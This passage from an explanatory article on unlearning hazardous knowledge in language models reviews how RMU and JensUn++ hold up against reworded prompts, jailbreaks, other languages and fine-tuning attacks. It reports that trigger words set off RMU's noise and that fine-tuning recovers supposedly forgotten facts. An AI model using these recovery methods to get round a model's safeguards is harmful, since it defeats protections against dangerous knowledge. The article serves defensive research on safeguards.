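The proof relies on fairly standard assumptions about how neural networks work and covers any method that protects a model by using its weights to slow training. Rosati and colleagues think such methods could still prevent people from accidentally removing safeguards. They expect little protection against well-resourced attackers and suggest looking at hardware controls and encryption instead.

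The proof is a bigger problem for unlearning than for filtering, because once an attacker has restored normal training speed, an unlearned model recovers the knowledge quickly, while a model trained on filtered data still has to learn the subject.

### When users can only send prompts

Users of a closed-weight model can't add layers or choose learning rates, and they can fine-tune the model only if the company offers that as a service. Without that service, the unlearned model only has to withstand prompts. But RMU had already failed when Łucki and colleagues disguised dangerous terms in prompts, and any user can try rewording a question.

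Peleg and colleagues measured how much supposedly forgotten knowledge models reveal when questions are reworded. They tried to make models forget 25 facts about the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, then asked about each fact in many ways. For example, they asked directly how many seconds after liftoff the *Challenger* broke apart. They also asked the reverse, which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and asked indirectly by referring only to "the disaster of January 1986". They counted a fact as forgotten only if no version of the question got the model to reveal it.

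After RMU, a small Llama model gave 8% of the facts in answer to direct questions and 96% in answer to reverse ones. In another experiment, after RMU with narrower training data, the model answered all ten harmless questions containing "Challenger" with gibberish, including one about the Dodge car. When the researchers wrote the word in lower case, the model answered in ordinary words, though often wrongly. This supports the view of Łucki and colleagues that certain words trigger RMU's noise.

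In July 2026, Peleg and colleagues proposed an alternative, JensUn++, which trains the model to refuse. The model learns to match the original model's probabilities on retain questions and to give a fixed reply, such as "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information," on forget questions. The refusal comes at once in half of the forget examples and after the first part of the true answer in the rest, so that the model learns to stop even when it has begun to reveal the fact. The model still revealed 48% of the *Challenger* facts when trained without this second kind of example, and none when trained with it.

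The table shows the percentage of facts that models revealed when JensUn++ removed four topics of 25 facts each at the same time. The other topics were the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. The third column also covers jailbreaks, role-play and questions in French or Spanish. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the retain questions and repeated the ordinary test.

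| Model | Original | JensUn++ | With jailbreaks and other languages | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 88 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 89 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

The models withstood prompts well, and their average accuracy on retain questions fell by less than two points or rose slightly. Accuracy fell more on knowledge close to the forgotten topics. Ministral's accuracy on other facts about the same people and shuttle dropped from 38.7% to 22.7%.

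JensUn++ probably leaves much of the knowledge in the weights. Ministral began to output facts again after training on questions that didn't contain them. In a test on the *Challenger* facts, fine-tuning brought back 16% when the refusal began with "Unfortunately" and 48% when it didn't. That one word is unlikely to determine how much a model has forgotten. The fine-tuning was also a mild attack, with one learning rate for each model and no training on other forgotten facts.

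Hidden knowledge matters less if users can't access the weights, so these results support unlearning a short list of facts from a closed model. But JensUn++'s developers ran the tests themselves, using public events and celebrities instead of WMDP. None of the ten methods they compared was ordinary refusal training, which companies already use for a similar purpose, so it isn't clear how much JensUn++ would add to a company's existing safeguards.

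For hazardous biology, the best evidence that it is worth modifying a closed model after training comes from Circuit Breaking, which stopped the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models from using dangerous text in the prompt. Glarou and Jaggi found that adding RMU to filtering barely increased resistance to fine-tuning, but fine-tuning isn't the main threat to a closed model.

Using unlearning against hazards that a developer discovers late is still mostly a proposal. JensUn++ dealt with a hundred facts, while a field such as virology contains many thousands, and Wang and colleagues found that unlearning worked less well as the number of facts grew. A company that discovered dangerous knowledge in a closed model could immediately block the subject with input and output classifiers and use unlearning as a second barrier. If it planned to distil the model anyway, it could do so after unlearning, since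 distilling an unlearned model made the knowledge harder to recover in small experiments. It could then filter the subject out of the next model's training data.
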